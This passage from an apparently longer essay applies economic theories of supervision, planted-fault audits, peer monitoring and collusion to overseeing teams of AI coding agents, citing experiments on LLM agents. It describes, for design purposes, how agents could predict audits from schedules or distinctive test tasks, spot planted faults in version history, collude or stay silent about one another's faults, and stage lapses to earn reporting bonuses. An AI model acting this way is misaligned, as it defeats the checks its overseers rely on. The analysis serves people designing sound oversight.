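Ray also concludes that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. Take two teams of ten, with effort costs of 1 and 2, and two supervisors, with k at 0.25 and 0.5. At the lower noise level, total profit is 2.37 if the better supervisor oversees the better team and 1.87 if it oversees the weaker one. Better workers produce more for a given reward, so the principal gains more from being able to reward them strongly. The advice could reverse if the supervisor also corrected mistakes, because weaker agents would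 make more of them.

### Why more noise can mean less monitoring

Doubling σ in the table, which quadruples the noise variance, cuts the supervisor's monitoring from 6.25 to 1.56. The principal responds to the noisier measurement by reducing the team from 25 agents to 6.25 rather than by increasing monitoring, and a smaller team needs less supervision.

If the team can't shrink, monitoring may increase as σ rises. With ten agents and k at 0.25, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the best m from about 2.2 to 2.5. Raising σ further eventually reduces the best m, because the workers' rewards become so weak that measuring output accurately has little benefit.

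Ray's invariance result, that reward strength stays the same when the principal adjusts the team, still applies to the workers but not to the supervisor. The supervisor's bonus, β = b√(n/2), falls whenever the team shrinks. In his commentary on the simulations, Ray mistakenly attributes the stability to the supervisor's bonus, but his propositions and formulas show that it applies to the workers' rewards.

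He also argues that, for a team of fixed size, a supervisor is worth hiring when noise is moderate. When noise is low, a mechanical measure is good enough, and when it is very high, motivating the supervisor costs too much. With ten agents and k at 0.1, the supervisor increases profit when σ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but reduces it when σ is 0.01 or 0.4. If k is 0.25 instead, the supervisor doesn't increase profit at any level of noise.

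When the principal can also choose the team size, and G is a power function, the lower limit disappears. In the example with γ at 2, a supervisor is worthwhile whenever σ is below 1/(32k), which is 0.125 if k is 0.25. At very low noise, supervision makes a huge team manageable, so it is most valuable at noise levels where a fixed team wouldn't need it. Ray suggests that an organisation might begin without a supervisor, hire one as measurement improves and finally replace the supervisor with a mechanical system, though the last step makes sense only if the team can't keep growing.

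### Supervisors of supervisors

Once a team is too large for one supervisor, the user can add more supervisors and a second layer to watch them. According to an old argument, some control is lost at each layer. Suppose each layer passes on 90% of the effort that the one above it intended. After five layers, 59% remains, so if a worker costs 60% of what it would produce at full effort, the fifth layer makes the worker unprofitable.

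*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) finds that whether the loss accumulates in this way depends on what employees know about the checks. Loss of control may limit the size of the firm if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but if they can't tell, the height of the hierarchy places no limit on it.

The audit condition helps explain the difference. Suppose each supervisor, at every level, can audit an eighth of the tasks of each of the eight agents directly below it. If nobody can predict the audits, this is just enough to keep everyone working all the time. One supervisor is enough for eight workers, and nine are enough for 64. However many layers the user adds, there will be fewer than one supervisor for every seven workers.

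If an agent can predict the audits, it works only on the tasks the supervisor will check, an eighth of the total. A supervisor that likewise works only when it expects to be checked does only an eighth of its audits, so its workers are audited on one task in 64. AI agents could predict audits from a schedule left in a shared file, or from test tasks that look different from real ones.

Calvo and Wellisz also show why essentially identical employees may earn different wages at different levels. A supervisor that skips its work may let all eight of its subordinates skip theirs, so the principal should be willing to pay more for the supervisor's effort. Ray's supervisor receives a stronger reward than his workers for a similar reason.

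*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) derives the number of layers, effort, wages and how many people each manager oversees. In the optimal hierarchy, effort and wages fall from each layer to the one below. As the hierarchy expands without improvement in technology, the workers at the bottom exert less effort and earn less. Adding layers can therefore reduce each worker's output even when the hierarchy is optimal.

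### Testing the monitor with planted faults

Adding layers of supervision only moves the problem up, since someone still has to check the top supervisor. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor's pay depend on facts the principal already knows.

In Rahman's opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. A bonus for finding a mismatch would lead Bob to report one every night without counting, and a bonus for finding none would lead him never to report one. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie or to count. In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

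A second example, with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, shows how the payments work. Working and monitoring each take effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay. Suppose the principal usually tells Friday to work but, one time in ten, secretly tells him to shirk. Robinson earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work, 10 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. If he monitors, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which leaves 1 after his effort. If he always makes the same report without looking, he also expects 1. Slightly higher payments therefore make monitoring the better choice.

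Robinson doesn't have to monitor every time. The principal can ask him to monitor one time in five, without telling Friday when, and pay Friday 5 whenever Robinson monitors and sees him work. Friday's expected pay then just covers his cost of working.

The clinic's user could apply the same idea by planting a fault in one module in ten before the supervisor reviews it. Rahman describes similar tests in human workplaces. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, includes images of known quality among those workers assess.

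If the user pays only for reports of faults it planted, a supervisor that finds a genuine fault earns nothing for reporting it. Suppose a fifth of the other modules contain a genuine fault that the supervisor can't distinguish from a planted one. With the payments above, the supervisor still gains by reporting every fault it finds, because the prize for a planted one is so large. But the benefit of looking falls from 1 to 0.8, so the user has to raise all the payments by a quarter to cover the effort. The user could instead pay for any fault it can reproduce, and use the planted ones to measure how many the supervisor misses.

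Planted tests also take effort and can reduce output. In Rahman's example, the principal loses Friday's output whenever it tells him to shirk. It can avoid this loss by asking Friday to do something harmless for Robinson to detect, such as changing the colour of his socks. A software user can plant a fault in a copy of the module and discard the copy afterwards. Rarer tests take less effort but require larger payments. If the principal told Friday to shirk only one time in a hundred, Robinson would have to earn 100 for reporting it. Training with such rare prizes would have the same problem as training with rare penalties.

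The scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what the principal asked him to do, since both can then avoid effort. Rahman points out that keeping the instruction secret is still an equilibrium. With AI agents, the instruction might leak without collusion, for instance if the supervisor can see the planted fault in the project's version history.

Rahman uses the example to dispute Alchian and Demsetz's claim that the monitor should own the firm. If Robinson owned it, he would have to pay Friday out of his own pocket after Friday had done the work, so he would have a reason not to verify the work. Friday would foresee this and shirk. The argument assumes that the two won't deal with each other again, because otherwise Friday could retaliate. It applies most directly to a company that hires agents from other companies and also judges whether they have earned their fee.

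He also shows that the chain of monitors can end. Suppose the supervisor finds a shortcut whose reports are statistically indistinguishable from those of full monitoring, whatever the workers do. The shortcut must then detect skipped work as well as full monitoring does, so the principal can let the supervisor use it. The same reasoning applies to a shortcut for the shortcut. If the supervisor has finitely many options, the principal eventually reaches a monitoring method from which the supervisor can't profitably deviate without being detected. The principal therefore needs occasional monitoring that can detect the workers' lapses, but doesn't need to detect every lapse by the supervisor.

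### Monitors who have to do related work first

Bob can count the till without having cooked any of the meals, but in software or research, a monitor may need to have done similar work to recognise a bad result. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) models teams in which agents acquire the knowledge they need to monitor others through their own tasks.

Each task has one of two possible answers. An agent learns the answer to its task if it works and can only guess if it shirks. The principal knows the answer to one task, at the centre of its expertise. Similar tasks are more likely to have the same answer, so the principal can judge an agent's report by comparing it with the answer to a related task.

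Suppose neighbouring tasks have the same answer 90% of the time, and the principal pays an agent when its report matches its neighbour's answer. Working raises the chance of a match from 50% to 90%, so the payment has to be at least 2.5 times the cost of effort. On average, the agent receives 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 times that cost. For a task two steps away, the answers match only 82% of the time, and average pay has to be about 2.56 times the cost.

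The principal therefore does best to use a chain. It judges the agent closest to its own expertise, uses that agent's report to judge the next, and so on. For five agents in a row, each one step further away, total pay is 11.25 times the cost of one agent's effort. If the principal judged all five using only its own knowledge, total pay would be about 15.3 times that cost.

Reports in this chain affect only the pay of agents further from the principal. A report from the second agent would also be informative about the first, and using it could reduce payments. But each agent might then work only if it expected the other to work, which is the same problem as in Winter's model. Ichihashi and colleagues look for the cheapest contract under which everyone working is the only outcome that survives the agents' reasoning about one another. The principal therefore secures the first agent's effort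 before relying on its report, and can't use the second agent's report to set the first agent's pay.

In the clinic project, the user may understand the booking rules well enough to judge the calendar module but know nothing about payment software. The calendar agent could then review the reminders module, which uses the calendar's dates, and the reminders agent could review the refund notices from the payments module. An AI supervisor could instead read the payments agent's whole context, which a human reviewer can't do with a colleague's memory. But it would have to process all that text and would inherit any misunderstanding recorded there.

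The chain also affects which tasks the principal assigns. The team learns more from varied tasks, but agents are cheaper to monitor when their tasks are similar. If neighbouring answers matched only 75% of the time, each agent's average pay would have to rise from 2.25 to 3 times its cost. Ichihashi and colleagues find that the principal therefore keeps tasks too close to its own expertise and explores unfamiliar areas too little.

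Secrecy can reduce this bias. In the scheme that Ichihashi and colleagues propose, the principal usually spreads the agents widely across tasks, but occasionally gives some of them nearly identical tasks and promises large bonuses for matching reports. Since an agent sees only its own task, it can never rule out that another agent is able to judge its report. A user can easily keep the tasks secret by giving each agent a separate prompt that the others can't read.

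## Mutual monitoring: agents that check one another

Under mutual monitoring, agents do part of a supervisor's job, as when the calendar agent reviews the reminders module. They often find one another's faults while doing their own work. For example, the reminders agent might request a refund date from the payments module and get an error. A supervisor would have had to run the module separately to find that fault.

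However, a deliberate check takes effort, and the checker receives only part of the benefit. If a check takes three points' worth of effort and raises the grade by ten, an agent with a fifth of the grade, like a supervisor on an equal share, gains only two points from it, so the agent does better by leaving the check to someone else.

### How many checks a team needs

If every agent in a team of n checks every other, the team makes n(n − 1) checks, which is 90 for ten agents. If the agents form a ring and each checks only the next, ten checks are enough, the same number a single supervisor would need. A team of twenty would need 380 checks with full mutual checking and 20 in a ring.

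Making every agent responsible for checking every other can also leave work unchecked. Suppose a team of ten loses 20 points, or two points each, if a fault goes undetected, and any colleague can find the fault with effort worth one point. An agent that knows it is the only checker will check. If all nine colleagues could check, each would rather leave it to the others. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each checks about 8% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is 46%. With only two possible checkers, that chance is 25%. A ring avoids this problem because each check is one agent's job, but a single careless checker can let a fault through.

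### Assigning checks that nobody carries out

*Individual accountability in teams* (Marx and Squintani, 2009) describes a contract that requires agents to monitor one another and is effective even though they don't monitor. In the model, output is high only if both of two agents work. The principal can penalise an agent only by proving that this agent failed to do its own job, as many labour laws and union contracts require, and a poor result alone isn't enough. An agent that monitors its colleague can prove that the colleague shirked, but not that the colleague worked.

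If the principal tells the agents only to work, low output proves that somebody shirked but not who. The principal can't penalise either agent, so both shirk. Suppose the principal also tells them to monitor each other. If output is low and the payments agent has no evidence against the calendar agent, then either the payments agent shirked, or the calendar agent shirked and the payments agent didn't monitor it. The payments agent neglected a duty in both cases, so the principal can penalise it without knowing which duty it neglected.

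When output is high, both agents must have worked. Neither could have found evidence of shirking, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove that anyone neglected to monitor. The agents therefore work without monitoring each other. A principal that monitored them itself would sometimes have to audit them, since the audit condition requires a real chance of an audit. Marx and Squintani cite Intel, which relies on the members of a chip-design team to monitor one another and can turn to their evaluations if their part of the chip fails.

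The penalty must be at least as large as the payoff an agent loses by doing the work. If testing lowers an agent's payoff by four points and monitoring lowers it by three, a penalty of four is enough for both agents to test. But unless the penalty exceeds seven, there is another equilibrium in which one agent neither tests nor monitors and accepts the penalty. The other agent also skips its tests, but avoids the penalty by monitoring the first and proving that it didn't test.

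In larger teams, the principal has to make every agent responsible for monitoring every other, so ten agents are assigned 90 checks, though they still do none of them. A ring, in which each agent monitors one colleague, wouldn't work because low output and a lack of evidence from the payments agent could mean that someone outside its assignment had shirked. The number of checks is a problem only if the principal has to pay for them. If a company charged one point for each assigned check, the total would be 90 points for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred.

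The scheme changes if the clinic's user can see from logs whether an agent monitored its colleagues. The user would then see skipped checks even after a good result, and would have to promise credibly to ignore them. With such a promise, fewer assignments are enough. If testing uses four points and each check uses 1.5, the user can assign three checks to each agent. An agent could escape the penalty for a low grade only by having done all three checks, which use 4.5 points in total, so it prefers to do the testing.

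An AI agent might not disobey in the way the theory requires. A model that follows its prompt literally would carry out all 90 checks. A model trained under this contract might learn to ignore instructions to check, even in projects where the grade wouldn't reveal a fault. The basic argument also works only if a low grade proves that someone shirked. If a mistake in the user's specification lowered the grade, an agent with nothing to report might have done everything right.

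### Rewards for reporting a colleague

A share of the grade too small to make an agent work may still lead it to report a colleague. A fifth of ten points is less than the four points of effort that testing takes, but more than the half point it takes to report a lapse that the reminders agent has already noticed. *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* makes this argument about human workers, especially those inclined to repay good or bad treatment in kind. In its experiment, workers who shared in the firm's profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their peers.

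In *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, Park and Song (2025) have the principal pay an agent a bonus for each colleague it can prove shirked, but only if the project succeeds. They use this bonus to solve Winter's problem, in which each of two agents tests only if it expects the other to. In the earlier example, where testing cost 0.1, both agents might still skip it when offered rewards of 0.2 each. Winter's scheme ruled this out at a total cost of 0.6.

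Under Park and Song's bonus, an agent that expects its colleague to skip its tests can profit by monitoring that colleague. Because the bonus depends on success, the agent also has a reason to run its own tests. Without that condition, it could skip them and still earn the bonus by reporting its colleague. When both agents run their tests, there is nothing to report, so the principal never pays the bonus.

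Suppose monitoring costs 0.05 and finds proof of a skipped test 80% of the time. With rewards of 0.25 each, any bonus above about 0.31 makes testing by both agents the only equilibrium, at a total cost of 0.5. Reducing the rewards to 0.21 each would require a bonus above 1.31, which is more than the program is worth. As the rewards approach 0.2, the required bonus grows without limit.

In software, the reporting agent can often prove a fault easily by attaching an input that the user can run to make the module fail. A promised bonus may not influence an agent if nobody ever earns it because, like a penalty that no agent ever receives, it can't affect an agent's policy during training. To respond to the bonus, the agent would have to read the contract and work out what its colleagues will do.

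### Peer pressure and punishment

People also respond to what their colleagues think of them. Kandel and Lazear's *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992) analyses how shame, guilt, norms and mutual monitoring can sustain effort when workers share profits. Shame, unlike guilt, requires colleagues to see the lapse.

Suppose the n agents in the earlier example, who share output equally, also face peer pressure. Each bears a burden of k for every unit by which its effort falls short of the efficient level, 1. It then maximises e/n − ½e² − k(1 − e), so it chooses e = 1/n + k. With ten agents, k = 0.9 raises effort from 0.1 to 1, and no agent bears any burden because none falls short. If k is only 0.4, effort rises to 0.5, but the ten agents bear a total burden of 2. In *Peer pressure in an agency relationship* (Barron and Gjerde, 1997), the principal has to compensate workers for this burden as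 well as for their monitoring.

AI agents exert peer pressure on one another through messages. If the payments agent has just lost the instruction to test, a reminder from the calendar agent may be enough. But models that defer to an apparent consensus, as some did in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, may also give in when the other agents are wrong. A designer could instead include k in the training score, but would then have to measure each agent's effort.

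Several experiments let language models punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* uses a simulation called SanctSim, in which seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent joins a group with or without sanctions and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The simulation multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group receive 20 more tokens, each of which can buy a one-token reward or a three-token fine for a colleague. These members can therefore free ride in two ways, by contributing little and by leaving the fines to others.

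The human figures in the table come from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
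| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did, with hardly any fines. This doesn't show that their rewards caused the cooperation, since agents that contribute freely give one another little reason to punish. Rewards also leave the group with more tokens than fines do. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a fine destroys four tokens, including the one spent to impose it. The simulation changed the agents' labels every round, so they couldn't track repeat offenders. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

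Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that small models contributed less when they could punish one another. Four copies of a Qwen2.5 model played ten rounds of a similar game, and each could pay one token to take three from a colleague. This option raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the agents' final contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. At three sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors instead, but contributions still fell by half a token. These models are weak by current standards, so the result mainly suggests that copying a human institution may not reproduce its effect.

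Agents may not think of punishing one another unless the designer suggests it. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should adopt, and in 30 runs they never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another. They proposed penalties that the simulation or an overseer would impose. An evolutionary search for rules did produce peer punishment. A user who wants the calendar agent to punish the payments agent should probably specify how.

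### Withdrawing effort in repeated work

Agents that work together repeatedly can punish a teammate's lapse by working less. Yeon-Koo Che and Seung-Weon Yoo based a theory of team incentives on this threat in 2001. Suppose two agents share a grade equally, and each agent's tests add six points to the grade but take effort that the agent values at four points. In a single project, neither agent tests, because each would receive only three points for its own tests. Over many projects, each can keep testing as long as the other does, and stop for good after a lapse.

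An agent that skips its tests then gains one point immediately but loses, in every later project, the two points each agent earns when both test. The threat deters skipping if the chance of another project is always at least one third. In a team of ten, skipping gains 3.4 points, so the chance has to be at least 63%. Larger teams therefore need longer relationships, and everyone has to learn when an agent skips its tests.

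If the agents know which project is last, none of them has a reason to test in it. The threat then fails in the project before it, and in every earlier one back to the first. Teo's models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory predicts. But telling them they had reached the final round didn't make them contribute less, so they apparently hadn't reasoned backwards from the end.

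*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four games where each player gains by failing to cooperate. None of the models cooperated when a game was played only once. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when the other players varied. Contracts, in which players agree to pay one another for particular actions, were among the most effective arrangements. In the clinic project, the other four agents could each agree to pay the payments agent 0.6 points if it ran its tests. The payments agent would then receive 2.4 points on top of its own share of two points, enough to cover the tests' cost of four points, and each colleague would still gain 1.4 points.

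Many agents start a project with an empty context window and don't remember who skipped tests last time. The user can give them a record of earlier lapses, or treat the many handovers within one long project as repeated rounds. But if the calendar agent punishes the payments agent for skipping tests by skipping its own, the user loses both sets of tests. Refusing to accept an untested module is a better sanction, because it takes little effort and holds back only the doubtful work.

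### Making effort visible to colleagues

Letting one agent see another's effort can reduce the rewards they need, even in a single project. Winter showed in 2010 how this depends on whether the agents' efforts are complements. In the earlier two-agent example, the total reward fell from 0.6 to 0.33 when the calendar agent could see whether the payments agent had tested.

The effect is larger with all five modules. Suppose the program works only if every module does, an untested module works half the time, and testing costs 0.1. If the agents can't see one another's tests, each needs a reward of 0.2 to test when the others do. These rewards add up to 1, the whole value of the program. If the agents work in sequence and each tests only if everyone before it did, the other four skip their tests if the first agent skips its own. The chance of success then falls from 1 to 1/32, so the first agent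 needs only about 0.103. The next four need 0.107, 0.114, 0.133 and 0.2, for a total of about 0.66.

If the agents' efforts are substitutes, visibility doesn't help in this way. When two agents search for the same fault, the second has more reason to search if it sees the first skip, so the first loses less by skipping.

AI agents can easily share their logs and test results. The user has to decide how the agents should respond when one of them fails to test its module, since a rule that the others then stop testing would leave several modules untested instead of one. The agents also have to be able to tell useful effort from mere activity.

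### Whether agents notice a bad teammate

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied how teams respond when one member misbehaves. In each team, four copies of GPT-5.4 mini worked in a simulated kitchen, where they had separate roles and a shared chat. The team had 180 seconds and at most 250 actions to serve as many onion and tomato soups as it could.

In three quarters of the 720 runs, a hidden prompt made one agent misbehave about 30% of the time. The agent broke promises it had made in the chat, took over its colleagues' tasks, or left items on inconvenient tables. The runs covered three kitchen layouts and two monitoring instructions. The table gives averages for the weaker instruction, which told agents to point out bottlenecks and question the relevant colleague.

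| Misbehaviour | Soups served | Actions before a colleague noticed | Runs where a colleague named the agent | Runs where one message also described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Breaks promises | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Takes over tasks | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Misplaces items | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

Misplaced items did the most damage and were the hardest to explain, because the delay appeared several steps after the item was misplaced. In 64 of 90 such runs, agents repeated the same request without adding information.

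The high naming rates overstate how vigilant the agents were. A separate program prompted them to speak when it detected signs of trouble, such as a stalled pot, and their instructions then required them to address one player by name. Heo and colleagues argue that teams recover when a single message both names the agent and describes the problem, but their evidence is a correlation, and problems that are easy to describe may also be easier to work around.

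The experiment can't show whether peers deter shirking, because the bad teammate's behaviour was fixed and the other agents could only adapt to it. When that teammate broke promises, 48.3% of the other agents' corrections were changes to their own plans, such as doing the job themselves.

Heo and colleagues also tested a stronger instruction, which told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and confront that player. They report that output rose from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams with a member that misplaced items. In teams with no bad member, output fell from 8.0 to 5.0 because agents treated ordinary delays as failures. Each accusation also interrupted the speaker and the accused. On these figures, the stronger instruction raises average output only if more than about 59% of teams contain a member that misplaces items.

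Even that may be too favourable. According to the averages in the table, output was 4.7 under the weaker instruction when an agent misplaced items, which would leave almost no gain. The loss in teams without a bad member is large whether they started from 7.4 soups or 8.0.

### Collusion and leniency

A checker and the agent it checks may both gain if the checker doesn't report what it finds. If the payments agent faces a penalty of 20 for skipping its tests, it would pay a colleague almost 20 not to report it, so the reward for reporting has to be at least as large. Jean Tirole analysed this problem for human supervisors in 1986. Agents that can't pay each other can still trade favours. Two agents that check each other could each save four points of testing and three of checking by agreeing to report nothing.

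How the checks are arranged affects how easily agents can make such a trade. Ten agents need ten checks whether they work in five pairs or form a ring, but in pairs, two agents are enough to collude. In a ring, the payments agent doesn't check its own checker, so it can't offer silence in return, and a trade of favours would have to include all ten agents. Repeated work also makes collusion easier, because an agent can punish a colleague that breaks the agreement. A user who keeps the same pairs together to encourage discipline may therefore make them more likely to keep silent about each other.

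Marx and Squintani's contract resists collusion as long as the agents' lapse lowers the grade. If both agents skip their tests and the program fails, neither has evidence against the other, and the principal can penalise both. The contract doesn't protect against tests that check nothing useful but don't lower the grade.

With Park and Song's bonus, agents may gain by staging a lapse. Two agents with rewards of 0.21 and a bonus of 1.32 expect a combined payoff, net of effort, of 0.22 if both test, but about 0.59 if one deliberately skips testing and the other reports it. With rewards of 0.25 and a bonus of 0.32, staging a lapse reduces their combined payoff from 0.30 to about 0.23. Slightly higher rewards with a much smaller bonus are therefore safer when agents can coordinate.

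Copies of one model may be lenient with one another without agreeing to be. Separate firms that want to collude have to agree on terms and deter one another from cheating, but copies with similar prompts may make the same choice without doing either. Copies may also miss the same faults. Suppose each checker finds 80% of faults. Nine independent checkers would together miss about one fault in two million. But if no copy of the model can detect 15% of faults, nine copies would together miss at least 15%.

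If skipping checks lowers their shared grade, copies of an agent that expect to make the same choices have a reason to check one another's work, since they would all skip together and all lose. If the faults harm only the user, the same reasoning gives them a reason to stay silent. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proposal for markets of language-model agents in which a fixed program watches for collusion and imposes escalating penalties.

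The clinic's user could choose a checker from another model family, which is less likely to miss the same faults as the payments agent. Drawing the checker at random after the module is finished would prevent the payments agent from arranging the checker's silence in advance. The user could also plant faults, as in Rahman's scheme, to measure how often the checker fails to report one, whether it missed the fault or chose to stay silent.

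## Supervisor or peers: the direct comparisons

The clinic's user could have a supervisor, the calendar agent, or both check the payments module. If one is already checking, the other may add little. How much it adds depends on whether the agents' efforts are complements or substitutes.

### When peers can replace a supervisor

*Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams* (Gershkov and Winter, 2014) analyses agents who work one after another. Each agent has a probability q of seeing whether any given earlier colleague worked, and the principal never learns what the agent saw. The principal can buy a signal of an agent's effort that is right with probability π, and greater accuracy costs more. Since payments can't be negative, the cheapest contract pays an agent only if the project succeeds and the signal indicates that the agent worked.

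Let P be the chance of success when everyone works, and Q the chance when one agent shirks and the others react to what they see. If effort costs e, the principal's expected payment to the agent is

πPe / [πP − (1 − π)Q].

The payment falls when Q falls, because an agent whose lapse does more damage to the project has more to lose by shirking.

In the earlier two-module example, P is 1 and testing costs 0.1. Suppose the payments agent goes first and the principal can hire a supervisor whose signal is right 90% of the time.

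| Agent | Q | Expected pay, no supervisor | Expected pay, with supervisor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, if the calendar agent can't see its tests | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| Payments, if the calendar agent can see its tests | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.103 | 0.030 |
| Calendar, in either case | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.106 | 0.094 |

If supervision costs 0.05 per agent, the principal should supervise both agents when they can't see each other's work, but only the calendar agent when they can. The calendar agent would skip its own tests if it saw that the payments agent had skipped, and this threat deters the payments agent from skipping, which mostly replaces the need to supervise it. The calendar agent still needs supervision because no agent works after it and could respond to its lapses. Gershkov and Winter prove more generally that, when identical agents' efforts are complements, the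 principal should monitor later agents more closely than earlier ones.

The threat disappears when efforts are substitutes, as when two agents search for the same fault. With the earlier figures for fault-finders (a cost of 0.04 and a ½ chance each of finding the fault), the supervisor reduces each agent's expected pay from 0.12 to about 0.043, whatever the agents can see. The principal's best level of monitoring therefore doesn't depend on q. It is also higher than for complements with the same chance of success when everyone works. The abstracts of the 2014 version and the published article, *Formal versus Informal Monitoring in Teams* (2015), reverse this last comparison, but the proof supports closer monitoring of substitutes.

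For the clinic, whose modules are complements, shared test logs could save the user some supervision. But the saving is in rewards, so it matters only to a user who pays the agents. It also depends on the payments agent foreseeing that its colleague will stop testing, and the payments agent won't foresee this if it has lost the instruction to test.

### Reporting upward or dealing with it as a team

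Peers can also give a supervisor information. Towry (2002), in *Control in a Teamwork Environment*, compared this arrangement with one in which team members deal with a lapse themselves. In her experiment, 128 business students worked in pairs for 20 rounds. Each student chose high or low effort every round and then saw the partner's choice.

Under upward reporting, each student's pay depended on what their partner reported to management. Two students who worked hard and reported honestly earned 10 points each, while two who slacked and covered for each other earned 20 each. A student who exposed a slacking partner gained 10 points, and the partner lost 20.

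Under the other scheme, nobody reported anything and pay depended on the pair's joint output. In odd rounds, two hard workers earned 10 points each and two slackers earned 8 each. If only one slacked, the slacker earned 14 and the partner earned 4. In even rounds, choosing low effort didn't affect a student's own pay but reduced the partner's pay by 10 points, so students could punish their partners without losing any points in that round.

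Towry also varied how close the partners felt. She assigned students to colour groups on arrival, then paired some with a member of their own group and others with someone from the other group. The table shows how many times out of 20 each pair chose high effort in the ten odd-numbered rounds.

| Scheme | Partners from different groups | Partners from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Upward reports | 11.4 | 7.1 |
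| Joint output, with punishment by the partner | 10.3 | 15.9 |

Closer partners cooperated more under both schemes, but when they reported on each other to management, they cooperated against management. Students paired with someone from their own group chose low effort 67% of the time, yet 87% of reports to management were favourable. Even when partners came from different groups, only about a third of students exposed a slacking partner and collected the bonus.

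Under the joint-output scheme, close partners chose high effort in 96% of even rounds and hardly used punishment, so punishment doesn't explain their high effort. Students from different groups punished more often, after 27% of low choices, and still worked less.

Management in Towry's study never observed anyone's effort, so her results are evidence against a supervisor that relies on what peers tell it, but they offer little evidence about one that inspects the work. The clinic's supervisor could run the payments module instead of asking the calendar agent whether it works. It is still unclear whether copies of one model behave like members of the same colour group. A designer could investigate this easily by telling some agents that they belong to the same team and others that they don't.

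### Teams that choose their own monitor

Alchian and Demsetz argued that teams need a central monitor because members would leave monitoring to one another. In a 2005 experiment by Potters, Sefton and van der Heijden, teams with a manager made more effort than teams without one, which seemed to support this argument, but the teams without a manager could not link pay to effort. In *Monitoring in Teams*, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2008) gave both arrangements the same monitoring technology and let teams vote on which to use.

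Each group had five workers and an observer. In every round, each worker had 10 tokens to keep or put into a project that tripled them. Without monitoring, the workers shared the proceeds equally, so each token a worker put in returned 0.6 tokens to that worker. Two units of monitoring, or four in some groups, tied half the proceeds to individual contributions and raised the return to 1.8 tokens. Five units tied all the proceeds to contributions and raised it to 3.

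Under peer monitoring, each worker could buy one unit for one token. Under central monitoring, the observer bought the units and kept a quarter of the proceeds. The workers completed five rounds without monitoring and five under each arrangement. They then voted three times, and each vote decided the arrangement for the next five rounds.

Peer monitoring won 71 of the 72 votes. In 93% of the rounds that followed, the workers bought enough monitoring to make contributing worthwhile. They usually bought more than they needed, which cost little and helped them avoid failure. If all five monitored and contributed fully, each earned 29 tokens, compared with 22.5 under a perfect observer. If too few monitored and nobody contributed, a worker who had paid for monitoring ended up with 9. On these figures, a worker who always monitors earns more with peers than with a perfect observer if peer monitoring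 succeeds in more than 67.5% of rounds.

Grosse and colleagues then tripled the price of monitoring for workers and left the observer's price unchanged, which raised the break-even rate to 77.5%. The observer now won 61% of 18 votes, but in groups that kept peer monitoring, it still worked in almost 90% of rounds, and those groups earned more than the other groups.

A final version came closer to Alchian and Demsetz's argument. Each unit of monitoring cost the worker who bought it more than that worker got back, so selfish workers would buy none. At first the workers bought a good deal anyway. They contributed an average of 5.2 tokens under peer monitoring, compared with 3.7 with no monitoring and 6.5 under the observer. Seven of the eight groups chose peer monitoring in the first vote. The workers then cut back on monitoring, and in the third vote five groups chose the observer.

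These votes are a poor guide for the clinic's user, because the workers wanted to avoid giving up a quarter of the proceeds, but the user pays a supervisor only for its tokens. The reliability of each arrangement before the votes is more informative. When monitoring costs were equal, workers bought enough monitoring in 95% of rounds and observers in 82.5%, so giving the job to a central monitor didn't in itself make monitoring more dependable. The experiment measured who would pay for monitoring, not who was better at it, since every unit of monitoring in the game worked perfectly, whereas an AI supervisor can spend many tokens checking the payments module and still miss the fault.

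### Central and peer coordination in AI teams

The largest comparison for AI agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, and the teams had at most four agents.

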